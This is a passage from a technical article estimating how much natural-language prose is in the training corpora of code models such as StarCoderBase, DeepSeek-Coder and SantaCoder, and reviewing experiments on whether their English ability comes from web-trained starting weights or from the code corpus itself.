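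| Granite, 20 billion | Language data | 20% of the second phase | 2.9% |
| OpenCoder, 8 billion | Code-related web pages | 7.7% before sampling | About 10% |
| Seed-Coder | Web pages about code or mathematics | All of the first trillion tokens | At least 17% |
| Mellum 2 | Web and general knowledge | 70%, 44% and 23% by phase | 56% |

The DeepSeek-Coder figure is still not fully comparable because it includes Markdown from repositories. Guo and colleagues don't report Markdown and Stack Exchange separately, so the share of text from outside repositories could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. The figures in every row, like StarCoder's "roughly 20%", cover whole documents, including any code in them.

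### Text written by web-trained models

Some corpora contain text that developers generated for training, in addition to the AI-written files that now appear on GitHub. Microsoft's phi-1, for example, trained partly on programming textbooks generated by GPT-3.5. Such text can include some of what the model that generated it learned from the web. An explanation of rounding might use friends splitting a restaurant bill, even if the code it explains contains no such example.

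OpenCoder's final 100 billion training tokens included 0.9 billion tokens of textbook-style explanations. Huang and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct to write these about programs generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and both models were trained on web data. Another 2.7 billion tokens were functions and tests written by a language model. The generated material makes up 3.6% of the final stage and about 0.14% of all pretraining. It may have more influence than its share of the data suggests, because the learning rate was falling during the final stage, which is when Kojic and colleagues consider a model most sensitive to data quality.

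Mellum 2 relied on generated text much more heavily. Its web category includes large synthetic collections derived from Common Crawl, rewritten Wikipedia pages and synthetic encyclopedia articles. Its code category includes generated explanations, reviews and answers to programming questions. JetBrains' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) lists the models that generated this text as "not specified", and the company gives no sizes for individual datasets.

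Web-trained models can also influence a corpus by helping to select its contents. Llama 2 helped select the Stack Overflow posts for StarCoder2. For Seed-Coder, ByteDance used DeepSeek's general chat model to rate about 222,000 source files, then trained a smaller model on the ratings to filter the rest. One criterion was readability, which included a reasonable amount of comments, so the ratings influenced which programmer-written comments Seed-Coder was trained on.

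## Calculating the natural-language share of a corpus

Developers often publish the size of each source in a corpus, but seldom how much of each source is prose. The natural-language share depends on both:

$$S = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

The weight *w* is the fraction of the training data that comes from source *i*, and *p* is the fraction of that source that is prose. The weights add up to 1.

A hypothetical corpus has 80 GB of source files and 20 GB of manuals. Comments make up 15% of the source files. Prose makes up 60% of the manuals, and the rest is sample code and links. The natural-language share of the corpus is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 24%, and half of that is in the source files. A developer who sorts whole files into "code" and "text" would report 20%, which is close only because counting the comments as code nearly cancels out counting the sample code and links as text.

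The "roughly 20%" for StarCoderBase comes from this kind of sorting, with *p* set to 1 for Markdown, issues, HTML and notebooks and to 0 for everything else. No published audit seems to measure the prose in a whole code corpus, so a better figure has to combine partial measurements with assumptions.

### Choices that change the result

A corpus's natural-language share can differ by several percentage points depending on whether it is measured in bytes or tokens. BigCode gives the size of StarCoder's corpus as 783 GB or about 250 billion tokens, which is 3.1 bytes per token. Documents with a lot of prose probably have more bytes per token. Lozhkov and colleagues, in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), equate 100,000 characters of a pull request with roughly 25,000 tokens, or 4 characters per token. The pull requests they kept take up 67.3 GB and yielded 19.5 billion tokens, so the actual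 average was about 3.5 bytes per token.

If the documents in StarCoder's corpus average 3.5 to 4 bytes per token, sources that make up 23.5% of the bytes make up only 18% to 21% of the tokens. This might explain why Li and colleagues wrote "roughly 20%" beside parts that add up to 23%, though they don't say so.

The unit of measurement matters more when a corpus includes non-English text. Guo and colleagues report that 3% of DeepSeek-Coder's corpus is Chinese but don't give the unit. If they measured bytes, the Chinese articles contain only about 1% of the corpus's characters, since a Chinese character usually takes three bytes.

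Each source should be weighted by its share of the training mix, which can differ from its share of the stored data. In StarCoder's corpus, Markdown, issues, TeX and reStructuredText make up 16.9% of the stored volume but 18.0% of the training mix, because Li and colleagues reduced the weight of commits, JSON, YAML and CSS. The gap is much larger for Code Llama's code stage, where general natural language took up about 79% of the disk space but supplied 7% of the tokens.

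The fraction *p* is hardest to estimate for mixed documents. A README contains commands and web addresses, and a bug report may consist of two sentences and eighty lines of error log. Li and colleagues noticed that issues written by bots tended to be long and full of logs and links, so removing them probably raised the proportion of prose in the rest. For StarCoderBase, a 10-point error in *p* changes the total by 1.0 point for Markdown, 0.7 for issues, 0.4 for HTML, and 0.1 for TeX and reStructuredText combined.

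Some comments in the training text are labels that the developers inserted. Zheng and colleagues put a comment such as `# language: Python` before each segment of CodeGeeX's training data. Guo and colleagues put each file's path in a comment at the top of the file. They list 603 million files averaging about 1,300 bytes, so a 40-character path would add about 3% to the code part of the corpus. Anyone who measures comments after this step would count the paths as prose.

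Counting names in code as natural language changes the share more than any other choice. A reasonable argument for counting them draws on *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, by Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, which distinguishes closed and open categories of words in both English and code. Closed categories, such as English conjunctions or the Java keywords `for` and `if`, almost never gain new members. Open categories grow all the time, because people invent nouns and verbs in English and names in Java to express new ideas. On this view, names carry much of a program's content. But while some names, such as `registeredStudent`, are recognizable English, others, such as the common counter name `i`, are not.

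In the restaurant-bill file, names make up about a third of the characters classed as code. If the same were true of StarCoder's source files, counting names would add about 20 percentage points to the natural-language share. The totals below exclude names, as does the definition of in-file prose.

### StarCoderBase

The largest unknown for StarCoderBase is the comment share of its source files. *Code Needs Comments* (Song, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured this share for ten programming languages in StarCoder's data by dividing the number of characters in comments by the total number in the files, ignoring spaces and line breaks. The share ranged from 12.1% for PHP and TypeScript to 21.9% for Python. For the ten languages together it was 16.7%, within the 10% to 25% guessed earlier.

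Markdown, issues, TeX and reStructuredText make up 18.0% of the corpus by volume. HTML, notebooks and RMarkdown bring the total to 23.5%. Commits are another 4.2%, which leaves 72.3% for all other source files. Each 10 percentage points of comments in those files therefore adds about 7.2 points to the natural-language share of the corpus.

The table gives two estimates of prose as a percentage of the corpus. The generous estimate counts all text in the prose-heavy sources as prose. The strict estimate counts 20% of the HTML, because the filter required at least that much visible text, and assumes that half of each other prose-heavy source is prose.

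| Source | Weight | Generous estimate | Strict estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 9.77 | 9.77 | 4.89 |
| Issues | 7.09 | 7.09 | 3.55 |
| TeX | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| reStructuredText | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| HTML | 3.83 | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| Notebooks | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0.86 |
| RMarkdown | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| *All prose-heavy sources* | *23.52* | *23.52* | *10.61* |
| Other source files, 12.1% comments | 72.31 | 8.73 | 8.73 |
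| Other source files, 21.9% comments | 72.31 | 15.81 | 15.81 |
| Commits | 4.17 | Left out | Left out |
| **Total with few comments** | | **32.2** | **19.3** |
| **Total with many comments** | | **39.3** | **26.4** |

The low comment share is almost certainly too low for the corpus as a whole, because it applies PHP's sparse commenting rate to every language. Multiplying each of the ten languages' share of the corpus by its own comment share and adding the results gives 9.4 points, more than the 8.7 in the table. That total excludes C, which is 7% of the corpus, and dozens of smaller languages that Song and colleagues did not measure.

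Ignoring spaces, by contrast, makes the comment shares slightly too high, because code contains a lot of indentation and so loses more characters than comments do. When Song and colleagues removed all the comments from the Python files, the token count fell from 20.8 to 16.7 billion. Comments were thus 19.7% of the Python tokens, compared with 21.9% of the characters. If the other languages differ by the same proportion, the totals in the table fall by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

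A more basic problem, raised by Matskevich and Gordon, is that not every comment is prose. Song and colleagues' count also omits error messages and other strings, which partly offsets the resulting overcount.

The totals leave out commit messages and the comments in the code around each change. If that code has the same comment share as other source files, including both would add between 0.5 and 0.9 points, nearly all of it from comments.

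With the average comment share of 16.7%, the strict estimate is 22.7% and the generous one is 35.6%. The true figure is probably between them, around a quarter to a third of the corpus. The "roughly 20%" figure is therefore likely too low an estimate of all the prose, even though it includes a good deal of code and markup that isn't prose.

Someone with access to the corpus could narrow this range in a few days. They could pick *n* characters at random, with each source represented according to its weight, and mark whether each one falls within a piece of prose. The standard error of the resulting share is

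$$\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}$$

For a share near 30% and a sample of 1,000 characters, the standard error is 1.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±3 points. The person labelling the sample would still have to decide how to classify names, licence notices and lists of links.

### DeepSeek-Coder and SantaCoder

DeepSeek-Coder's published natural-language share of 13% excludes the HTML, TeX, notebooks and RMarkdown in the source-code part of its training data. These prose-heavy files make up 7.8% of the whole mix, so counting them as natural language raises the share to 20.8%.

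No one seems to have published comment shares for DeepSeek's files. The files come from GitHub and went through filters like StarCoder's, so the same range of 12.1% to 21.9% is a sensible substitute. It adds between 9.6 and 17.3 points:

$$S = 20.8\% + 79.2\% \times (12.1\% \text{ to } 21.9\%) \approx 30\% \text{ to } 38\%$$

The strict estimate, which counts all the Chinese articles but only half of the English text, is 20% to 28%. Both ranges are very close to StarCoderBase's, although the published figures of 13% and "roughly 20%" make the corpora look quite different. Most of that difference arises because Guo and colleagues counted HTML and notebooks as code, while BigCode counted them as natural language.

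These estimates for DeepSeek-Coder mix units, because they apply shares measured in disk space or characters to percentages that probably describe tokens. They are accurate to within a few percentage points at best.

The calculation is simpler for SantaCoder because its corpus had no separate natural-language documents, so the natural-language share is just the comment share. Song and colleagues measured comment shares of 21.9% for Python, 19.2% for Java and 13.5% for JavaScript. Weighting these by the volume of each language that Ben Allal and colleagues started with gives 18.2%.

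The comment filter then removed files with almost no comments. Assuming, as before, that files above its upper limit made up 2% of the volume and were 90% comments, the share of comments and docstrings rises to perhaps about 20% of SantaCoder's training text overall, and from 13.5% to 17% in JavaScript.

A developer can also raise the natural-language share without collecting new documents. Song and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Code Llama to add comments to StarCoder's Python files. In the files they kept, the comment share rose from 23% to 38%. A share measured on the original dataset may no longer apply once comments are added this way. The added comments also come from a model that was initialized from one trained on web text.

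### Tokens processed and distinct tokens

A modest share of a long training run can be a lot of text. Based on the published shares, StarCoderBase trained on 200 billion tokens of natural language (20% of one trillion) and DeepSeek-Coder on 260 billion (13% of two trillion). OpenAI trained each GPT-3 model on about 300 billion tokens, most of them prose. By this measure, StarCoderBase trained on about two thirds as much natural language as GPT-3, and DeepSeek-Coder on nearly nine tenths as much.

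Including comments, using the estimates above, raises these amounts to between 190 and 390 billion tokens of prose for StarCoderBase and between 410 and 760 billion for DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder therefore probably processed more prose than GPT-3 did, although Guo and colleagues describe 87% of its data as source code. Code Llama 7B processed far more than either code model. At a lifetime share of 80%, it processed about 2 trillion tokens of prose, most of them before its code stage.

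These amounts include repeated text. StarCoderBase made about four passes over its corpus, so the published 20% corresponds to about 50 billion distinct tokens of natural language, and the wider estimate to between 48 and 98 billion. If OpenAI repeated little of GPT-3's text, StarCoderBase trained on about a sixth as much distinct natural language as GPT-3, compared with two thirds as much when repeats are counted.

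The estimate of four passes depends on the corpus having 250 billion tokens, a figure that comes only from BigCode's download page. *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow*, a report from the Stanford research centre CRFM on how open BigCode was about StarCoder, repeats that page's wording, so it isn't an independent count.

The Python stage allows a rough check. Li and colleagues describe StarCoder's 35 billion tokens of Python as roughly two epochs, and the Python files take up 60.4 GB, which gives about 3.5 bytes per token. At that rate, the whole training mix would be about 220 billion tokens, and StarCoderBase would have made four and a half passes over it instead of four. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with GPT-3.

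StarCoderBase had processed the Python files about four times before the extra training, and StarCoder had processed them about six times by the end of it. If comments were 19.7% of the tokens in the extra training, the model processed nearly 7 billion tokens of comments, all of which it had already trained on.

Guo and colleagues don't give the number of distinct tokens in DeepSeek-Coder's corpus. If they repeated the natural language as often as the code, its 260 billion tokens come from about 35 to 40 billion distinct ones, fewer than in StarCoderBase's corpus. But developers often repeat small, high-quality sources more than large ones, so the real number could be quite different. For SantaCoder, the estimated 174 GB of final training data would contain about 9 to 12 billion distinct tokens of comments.

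This text is not all distinct, since it still includes every copy of a licence notice. The rest is also less varied than ordinary writing. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that technical, legal and instructional English is about as repetitive as code, and manuals and licences are mostly written in those kinds of English. A model probably learns less about the world from a billion tokens of documentation than from a billion tokens of general web pages.

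In the table, "stated" marks values that a developer or researcher published, and "computed" marks values calculated from those, often using the assumptions described above. All shares of the full mix exclude names in code, and the shares for StarCoderBase also exclude commits.

| Quantity | StarCoderBase | DeepSeek-Coder | SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 1 trillion (stated) | 2 trillion (stated) | 236 billion (stated) |
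| Distinct tokens in corpus | About 250 billion (stated) | Unknown | 50 to 58 billion (computed) |
| Passes over the corpus | About 4 (computed) | 6 to 8 for code (computed), unknown for text | 4 to 5 (computed) |
| Published natural-language share | "Roughly 20%" (stated) | 13% (stated) | Unknown |
| Prose-heavy documents, counted whole | 23.5% of bytes (computed) | 20.8% (computed) | None (stated) |
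| Actual prose within those documents | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply |
| Comments in other source files | 16.7% in ten languages (stated), unknown in the rest | Unknown | 18% to 20% (computed) |
| Total share, generous estimate | 32% to 39% (computed) | 30% to 38% (computed) | 18% to 20% (computed) |
| Total share, strict estimate | 19% to 26% (computed) | 20% to 28% (computed) | 18% to 20% (computed) |
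| Prose tokens processed | 190 to 390 billion (computed) | 410 to 760 billion (computed) | 43 to 48 billion (computed) |
| Distinct prose tokens | 48 to 98 billion (computed) | Unknown | 9 to 12 billion (computed) |

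## Separating inherited language ability from what the corpus taught

A code model initialized from a web-trained model may get its English ability from its starting weights or from its code corpus. A comparison can separate the two sources only if one changes and everything else stays the same. Comparisons of finished models rarely meet that condition. A few experiments designed for this purpose come closer, but they use much smaller models.

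### StarCoderBase beside web-trained models

Li and colleagues gave StarCoderBase two tests of English. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%. In CoQA, the model answers a series of connected questions about a passage. The F1 score for CoQA, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. GPT-NeoX and LLaMA, in the table below, are general models that had no separate code stage.

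| Model | Parameters | Training data | MMLU | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi | 16 billion | The Pile, then code | 27.8% | 0.59 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | The Pile | 32.9% | 0.73 |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | StarCoderData, then more Python | 33.9% | 0.67 |
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | StarCoderData | 34.2% | 0.67 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | Mostly general text | 35.1% | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | Mostly general text | 46.9% | 0.73 |

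StarCoderBase started from random weights and CodeGen-Multi from weights trained on the Pile, yet StarCoderBase scored higher on both MMLU and CoQA. Starting from weights trained on web text therefore doesn't by itself predict which of two code models will be better at English. StarCoderBase also scored 1.3 points higher than GPT-NeoX on MMLU, but well below it on CoQA. MMLU depends heavily on recalled facts, while CoQA supplies the facts and tests reading, so which of these two models does better depends on the ability tested.

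Most of the MMLU scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing. StarCoderBase is 9.2 points above it, CodeGen-Multi 2.8 and LLaMA-13B 21.9. The scores are averages over all subjects, including computer science and mathematics, so some of StarCoderBase's points may come from questions close to its training data. Model size also has a large effect. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B differ mainly in size and are 11.8 points apart, almost twice the gap between StarCoderBase and CodeGen-Multi.

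The differences between the models nearly disappear on simple sentences about people. Li and colleagues used StereoSet, which tests social bias with sentences such as "our housekeeper is" followed by a blank. Of the three possible completions, one is a stereotype, one contradicts it, and one is unrelated to the sentence. StarCoderBase preferred one of the two sensible completions to the unrelated one in 86.2% of cases, compared with 87.3% for CodeGen-Multi and 87.6% for LLaMA-13B. Between the two sensible completions, it chose the stereotype 55.5% of the time, closer to an even split than CodeGen-Multi (61.3%) or LLaMA-13B (63.4%). One possible reason is that manuals and bug reports contain fewer remarks about social groups than web pages do, but the test can't confirm this.

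StarCoderBase may also understand more English than it can use in an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems in English, it solved 8.4% when it had to reason in words and 21.5% when it could write a program instead. The two methods gave much closer results for the LLaMA models, and the 7-billion and 13-billion versions did slightly better in words.

Li and colleagues also report reasoning tests from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) and speculate that the mixture of code and natural language helped StarCoderBase do well on them. Its clearest advantages over GPT-NeoX came on formal tasks. It scored 44.0% against 20.4% on puzzles with abstract symbols, and 85.4% against 74.7% on closing brackets in the right order, a skill models learn from any code corpus. On questions from a law-school entrance exam, the two models scored 19.0% and 19.1%, about the same as guessing.

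### Why CodeGen-Multi might have scored lower

CodeGen-Multi may have lost some of its English ability. After training on the Pile, it was trained for another 300 billion tokens on code with no general text mixed in. GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the Pile without a later code stage, scored 5.1 points higher on MMLU, but it is also larger and comes from a different developer. Testing CodeGen-NL, the model that CodeGen-Multi started from, would be a better check, but it isn't in this comparison.

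Other models show that a code stage can reduce language ability somewhat, though the amount varies. Lemur's MMLU score was 4.4 points below Llama 2's, even though its training mix included some text. StarCoder scored only 0.3 points lower than StarCoderBase after its 35 billion tokens of Python, and its CoQA score didn't change. That is weak evidence against forgetting, because the extra stage was short and StarCoderBase had already trained on the same Python files several times. To keep Code Llama from losing earlier skills, Rozière and colleagues mixed in 6% code and 2% general text when they trained it to follow instructions.

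The number of training tokens doesn't explain the gap between CodeGen-Multi and StarCoderBase, since both models processed about 1 trillion. CodeGen-Multi scored lower despite training on more prose. About 640 billion of its tokens came from outside GitHub, while StarCoderBase processed an estimated 190 to 390 billion tokens of prose.

StarCoderBase trained on its manuals and issues throughout, whereas the only prose in CodeGen-Multi's last 300 billion tokens was in source files. StarCoderBase may have learned a good deal from technical prose, CodeGen-Multi may have lost what it had learned from the Pile, or both. The scores don't show which explanation is right. The two models also differ in design and in how their developers cleaned the data.

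### DeepSeek-Coder and its web-initialized successor

Two DeepSeek models of almost the same size allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B was trained from scratch, while DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 7B started from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a general model trained on web data. Guo and colleagues trained that model on another 2 trillion tokens to make v1.5, though the paper's conclusion gives 2 billion, presumably by mistake. Both coder models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens of code-heavy data, but the mixes were different.

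| Source | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Code stage of v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 87% | 70% |
| Markdown and Stack Exchange | 10% | 10% |
| Other text about code | None listed | 7% |
| Text about mathematics | None listed | 7% |
| General text | 3%, Chinese | 6%, Chinese and English |

Guo and colleagues reran the tests on both models with the same software. In the table, "base" means the model before it was trained to follow instructions, and "instruct" means the model after that training.

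| Test | Version | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | v1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Python problems | Base | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| MATH, solved by writing programs | Base | 19.2% | 24.7% |
| MMLU | Base | 36.6% | 49.1% |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | Base | 53.8% | 69.9% |
| WinoGrande, ambiguous references | Base | 57.1% | 63.8% |
| HumanEval, programming problems | Instruct | 66.1% | 64.1% |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | Instruct | 46.9% | 53.3% |
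| ARC-Challenge, school science | Instruct | 37.4% | 48.1% |

The web-initialized model did much better at language and slightly worse at programming. HellaSwag and WinoGrande come closer than MMLU to measuring what a model knows about ordinary life. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as someone washing a dog. In WinoGrande, it picks which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Guessing gives 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on WinoGrande.

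The from-scratch model beat random guessing by about half as many points as its successor, v1.5, on MMLU and WinoGrande, and by nearly two thirds as many on HellaSwag. On MMLU, it scored 11.6 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and v1.5 scored 24.1 points above. These fractions don't measure knowledge directly, because some questions are harder than others. But the model clearly learned something about everyday situations, even though it started from random weights and was trained mostly on source code.

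The 12.5-point gain on MMLU also overstates the effect of starting from DeepSeek-LLM's weights, because the code stage of v1.5 contained more natural language. About 600 billion of its 2 trillion tokens (30%) were natural language, compared with 260 billion for DeepSeek-Coder. The extra 340 billion included English text about subjects other than code, which DeepSeek-Coder's corpus mostly lacked.

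The training methods also differed. Guo and colleagues trained the first model partly to fill gaps in the middle of files and extended its context window to 16,000 tokens. They trained v1.5 only to predict the next token, in texts of up to 4,000 tokens. These differences seem unlikely to explain a 16-point gain on HellaSwag, but they could have affected the programming scores.

The results help explain the finding that starting from GPT-3 did not improve Codex's performance in Python. DeepSeek's web-initialized model also had no advantage on programming tests, and its gains appeared only on the other tests. Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best code models will be built on strong general models, because users describe what they want in ordinary language.

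### Code Llama and a twin trained from scratch

Rozière and colleagues removed most of these differences in an experiment with Code Llama 7B. They trained a second model with the same design and data mix, but from random weights. After 500 billion tokens, its training loss matched the loss Code Llama had reached with 240 billion fewer tokens. The gap between the two models grew during training.

Starting from Llama 2's weights thus saved about 240 billion tokens of training on this mix, nearly half the code stage. Producing those weights took 2 trillion tokens, so each token of the code-heavy mix lowered the loss roughly as much as eight tokens of Llama 2's training. The paper's claim that a Llama 2 start works better "for a given budget" holds only if the budget excludes those 2 trillion tokens. Total training length is the main remaining difference between the two models.

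Rozière and colleagues compared the two models by training loss, not by scores on language tests. The loss is an average over all tokens, and 85% of the tokens were code. If the final gap were 0.02 nats per token, Code Llama might predict every kind of token slightly better, or it might predict code equally well and the 15% of natural language better by 0.13 nats. In the second case, starting from a web-trained model would have helped only with natural language. Reporting the loss separately for code and natural language would show which is true, without any new training.

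The from-scratch twin was also trained on about 75 billion tokens of natural language, including 35 billion of general text. Even if someone tested it on MMLU, the score would reflect training on this mixture rather than on code alone.

### Changing the proportion of code

Two research groups trained many small models from random weights and changed only the mix of code and natural language in the training data. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used models with 374 million parameters. Their language data came from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, and their code from the GitHub part of the Pile.

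More code in a fixed amount of training means less text, so a lower language score could have either cause. To address this, Petty and colleagues used two settings. In the competitive setting, every model processed 132 billion tokens, and the share of code ranged from 0% to 90%. In the additive setting, every model processed 132 billion tokens of language, and the code came on top. If *m* is the share of code, the total is

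$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{lang}}}{1-m}$$

At 50% code, the model processed 264 billion tokens, half of them language. The researchers also trained models on the same total amounts of language alone, to separate the effect of code from that of longer training. They trained on each mixture with five sets of random starting weights.

Code helped with tasks that turn sentences into formal expressions. In one, a model received "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" and had to write an expression identifying who ate what and where the cake was. The test sentences used familiar words and phrases in new positions. On those with new structures, the best-fitting line rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code in the competitive setting, and by 16.5 in the additive setting. Petty and colleagues found that code made little difference to how well the models balanced their brackets,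 so the models seem to have become better at working out which noun played which role.

The result was the opposite when the answer had to be in English. Models trained on more code did worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, answering general knowledge questions, finding the meaning shared by related words, and understanding implied answers. For example, when a man who is asked whether he is afraid replies that sharks never attack anybody, the model has to recognize that he means no.

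These losses also appeared in the additive setting, where every model had the same amount of language, so a lack of English text can't fully explain them there. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller proportion of language weakens a model's bias towards linguistic patterns. Limited capacity is another possibility, since a model this small may lose some knowledge of English to make room for knowledge of code.

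Across a wider set of tasks from the BigBench collection, more code made the results more uneven. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, it significantly increased the spread of the effects and improved the most favourable quarter of them, but the average effect was not statistically significant. This analysis does not fully support the paper's broader claim that code tends to help in aggregate.

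### Models trained on nothing but code

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, extended the range to 100% code. They took their text from a large general collection with GitHub and Stack Exchange removed, and most of their code from The Stack. For this experiment they trained six 470-million-parameter models from random weights, each on 200 billion tokens. They reported results as changes relative to the model trained without code.

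| Share of code | Language reasoning | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4% higher | 3.4% lower |
| 75% | Roughly maintained | 31% lower |
| 100% | 18.3% lower | 86% lower |

The reasoning score combines tests such as question answering and sentence completion. The world knowledge score comes from two sets of factual questions, which a model can't usually answer by guessing. Guessing does raise the reasoning score, so a percentage drop in that score can understate what the model lost. If the text-only model scored 50% on reasoning tests where guessing gives 35%, an 18.3% drop would leave it at 40.9%, and it would have lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing.

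Even the model trained on "100% code" had some English in its corpus, because Aryabumi and colleagues did not remove comments. If comments made up 16.7% of the code, as they did in the ten languages that Song and colleagues measured in StarCoder's data, the model trained on about 33 billion tokens of comments. That was evidently enough for some of the reasoning tests but for very few of the factual questions.

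Under the same assumption, natural language made up about 38% of the 75% code model's training data, slightly above the estimate of a quarter to a third for StarCoderBase. At 75% code, reasoning held up but factual knowledge fell by nearly a third. StarCoderBase's respectable MMLU score is compatible with this result, but the text in the experiment covered general subjects, whereas StarCoderBase's prose is mostly technical. StarCoderBase is also about 33 times as large and was trained on five times as many tokens.

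Another part of the study comes closest to testing the effect of prose in a code corpus. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model only on web-collected code, then trained new models with part of that code replaced, keeping the total at 200 billion tokens.

| Replacement | Language reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 20% markup languages, such as Markdown and HTML | 2.8% higher | 15.7% lower |
| 15% issues, Stack Exchange posts and notebooks | 6.3% higher | 9.4% lower |
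| 10% artificial Python problems | 9% higher | 44.9% higher |

Discussions and notebooks improved reasoning more than markup did, although they made up a smaller part of the corpus. This fits the view that connected technical prose teaches a model some general language ability. But the Python problems helped most, with only 10% of the tokens. Aryabumi and colleagues describe them as proprietary, synthetic and formally verified. The gain may come from English task descriptions written by a web-trained model, if the problems include them, or from the clean and varied code itself. Readers can't tell which without knowing how much prose the problems contain.

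### When the order of training changes

Aryabumi and colleagues also varied the starting weights. One model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, and another trained on 200 billion tokens of code and markup and then on 200 billion of text, with 10% code kept in the second stage. The model that started with code scored 8.8% higher on language reasoning than the text-only model. Starting from an even mixture of code and text raised the score by 8.2%.

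The mixed start gave the best result for world knowledge, 4.1% above text alone. The paper says this model beat the one with a code start by 21%, but the gains it reports for each over a third model imply a difference of about 4%. The exact sizes of these effects are therefore uncertain, though the mixed start is ahead either way.

The experiment also provides evidence of forgetting. A model trained on an even mixture of code and text throughout processed 200 billion tokens of code, while one trained on code first and text second processed about 220 billion, including markup. Despite the similar amounts of code, the evenly mixed model scored 54.5% higher on programming. Evidently the order mattered, and ability from the first stage faded during the second. The same pattern appeared with 2.8 billion parameters, where the code-first model scored 43.1% below the evenly mixed one.

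This makes forgetting a more plausible explanation for CodeGen-Multi's low scores. However, the experiment used code first and then text, the reverse of CodeGen-Multi's order, and English ability may not fade at the same rate as programming ability. None of the starting models that Aryabumi and colleagues compare was trained on text and then code, as Codex, CodeGen-Multi and Code Llama were.

The results for models trained on code alone may not hold for larger models. Going from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters raised reasoning scores by 5% to 9% but nearly tripled world knowledge scores. The experiment that varied the proportion of code was run only at the smaller size, so a larger model might learn many more facts from the same comments.

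### The experiment that is still missing

Neither research group tested a code corpus with its prose removed. Petty and colleagues leave that test to future work and speculate that pairing code with a description of what it does may be important for the gains on other tasks. SantaCoder's comment filter can't substitute for that test because it changed the proportion of comments by only a few percentage points, and its developers evaluated the model mainly on code.

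A suitable experiment would need four models of the same design, covering two starts and two versions of the corpus. Let *Y* be the score on a language test. The effect of the web start, with no prose in the code corpus, is

$$Y(\text{web, no prose}) - Y(\text{random, no prose})$$

and the effect of the prose, for a model trained from scratch, is

$$Y(\text{random, prose}) - Y(\text{random, no prose})$$

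The fourth model, with a web start and prose, is necessary because the two effects may overlap. Suppose the scores were as follows.

| Start | Code without prose | Code with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26% | 34% |
| Web-trained weights | 40% | 44% |

In this invented example, prose adds 8 points to the from-scratch model but only 4 to the web-initialized one, whose earlier training already covered much of what the prose could teach. The web start adds 14 points without prose and 10 with it, so there would be no single correct way to divide the final 44% between the starting weights and the corpus. Prose could instead help the web-initialized model more, if comments and manuals mainly preserve its inherited English.

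Code Llama and its from-scratch counterpart cover the with-prose column, but only for training loss. The two DeepSeek models have language scores for roughly the same column, but their training mixes differ. None of the studies above covers the no-prose column, where the randomly initialized model matters most for determining what code teaches by itself. A model of StarCoderBase's size would be especially informative there because factual knowledge depends strongly on size.

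Removing comments and docstrings from source files shortens the corpus by about a sixth, so experimenters would have to add more code or train for less time. They could try both, using the two settings from Petty and colleagues. English words would also remain in names and error messages. Experimenters could also replace the names with arbitrary labels, but this would make the code less like what programmers write.

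Choosing a test is harder. A model that has never trained on sentences might fail an MMLU question because it can't read it, even if it learned the relevant fact from a program. Petty and colleagues raise a similar concern about their mixtures with very little language. One remedy would be to give all four models the same brief training in English before the test and compare how quickly they improve. But training long enough to teach the answers as well as the language would hide the difference the experiment is meant to measure.
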